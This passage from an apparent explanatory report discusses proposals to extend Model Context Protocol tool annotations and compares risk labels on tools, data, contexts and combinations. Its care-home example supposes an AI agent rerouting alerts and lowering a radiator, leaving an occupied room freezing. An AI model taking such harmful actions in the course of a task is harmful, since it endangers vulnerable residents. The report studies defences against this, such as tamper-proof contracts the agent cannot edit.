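Developers have proposed several additions to MCP's hints, but none has become part of the protocol. Five proposals were open in March 2026. Two were drafts, one for labels on trust and sensitive data and one for a broader set of governance labels. The other three would each add one hint, for unsafe output, secrets or trusted tools.

A group formed in April to study tool annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four drafts for the group to discuss, including the two from March. Under the charter, the group can make recommendations but can't change the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the July specification. None of the four drafts is in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October.

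The next Model Context Protocol specification is due on 30 March 2027. The project normally requires proposals to be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January. Richer labels are unlikely to make that deadline.

Another of the four drafts, called tool resolution, would let the application query the server about a particular call before making it. The heating server could then classify turning a radiator up as harmless and turning it down as needing approval. This would remove many of the 1,200 prompts. It wouldn't solve the problem in the table of four nights, though, because the agent sends the same command in every row and the heating server can't detect where the alerts go.

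### Labels on data, contexts and combinations

A label can be right more often if it applies to something other than a single tool. Someone also has to keep each kind of label accurate.

| What has the label | Example | What it can catch | What it misses | Who keeps it accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | "Delete shift" is destructive | Deletions that need a warning | Harm that depends on circumstances | The developer |
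| Data | Care plans are private | A care plan in an email to an outsider | A cold bedroom | The manager, who decides who may read them |
| A context | Room 9 is occupied, and it is freezing outside | Turning off the radiator there | Rerouted alerts, unless they have a label too | Care workers, with help from sensors |
| A combination | Lowering the heating while alerts leave the building | A cold bedroom that nobody knows about | Combinations nobody has thought of | Whoever maintains the hazard analysis |

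Data labels are the closest to becoming part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to a note attached to MCP's *SEP-1862* (2025), the draft on trust and sensitivity would mark tool results as private, sensitive or possibly malicious. The marks would stay with the session, so an application could still block an email several steps after the agent had read a care plan. Doshi and colleagues' rules for the calendar agent need much the same information. Like the graph searches of permissions, though, these labels would miss harms such as a bedroom left too cold.

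Context labels cover more hazards but are harder to assess. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had language models score the risk of each tool, of the user's instruction, and of the two together. The tool's score can be calculated once and stored, but the joint score depends on the details of each request. For example, downloading a medical report and sending a message are both routine, but sending the report to a group of colleagues is not. The scores helped the models recognise more dangerous requests, though they still missed some, especially where the risk came from the tool and the instruction together. All 1,200 test instructions were risky, so a model that objected to everything would have got a perfect score, and the test can't show whether joint scores would reduce false alarms.

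A label on a combination of actions could catch the danger in room 9 on the cold night without 1,200 prompts. When the agent sends room 9's alerts outside the building, the home's own software marks the room as unwatched until the alerts return to a handset carried by someone on shift. The heating system then rejects any command to lower the temperature if the night is cold and the room is both occupied and marked as unwatched.

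Under the earlier assumptions, the software would reject ten commands a month without asking the care workers anything. Rejecting them is better than asking for approval, because the room stays warm even if nobody is free to respond.

The mark has to last for days, because the agent may reroute the alerts on Tuesday and lower the heating on Friday. MCP won't store it, since the July specification removed sessions from the protocol, so the home's software has to store it somewhere the agent can't edit. Hungerford and colleagues distinguish a hint, which helps with a decision and can sometimes be wrong, from a contract, which has to be true. A rule that prevents hypothermia is a contract, so it belongs in the heating system and not in a tool's label.

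The facts the rule depends on can go out of date, sometimes within an hour. If nobody has recorded that a resident is back from hospital, the software will treat her bedroom as empty and let the agent turn off the radiator. MCP's cautious defaults are a good model here. The software must treat a bedroom as occupied unless a care worker has confirmed that it is empty, and as unwatched unless someone on shift has answered a test alert from that room.
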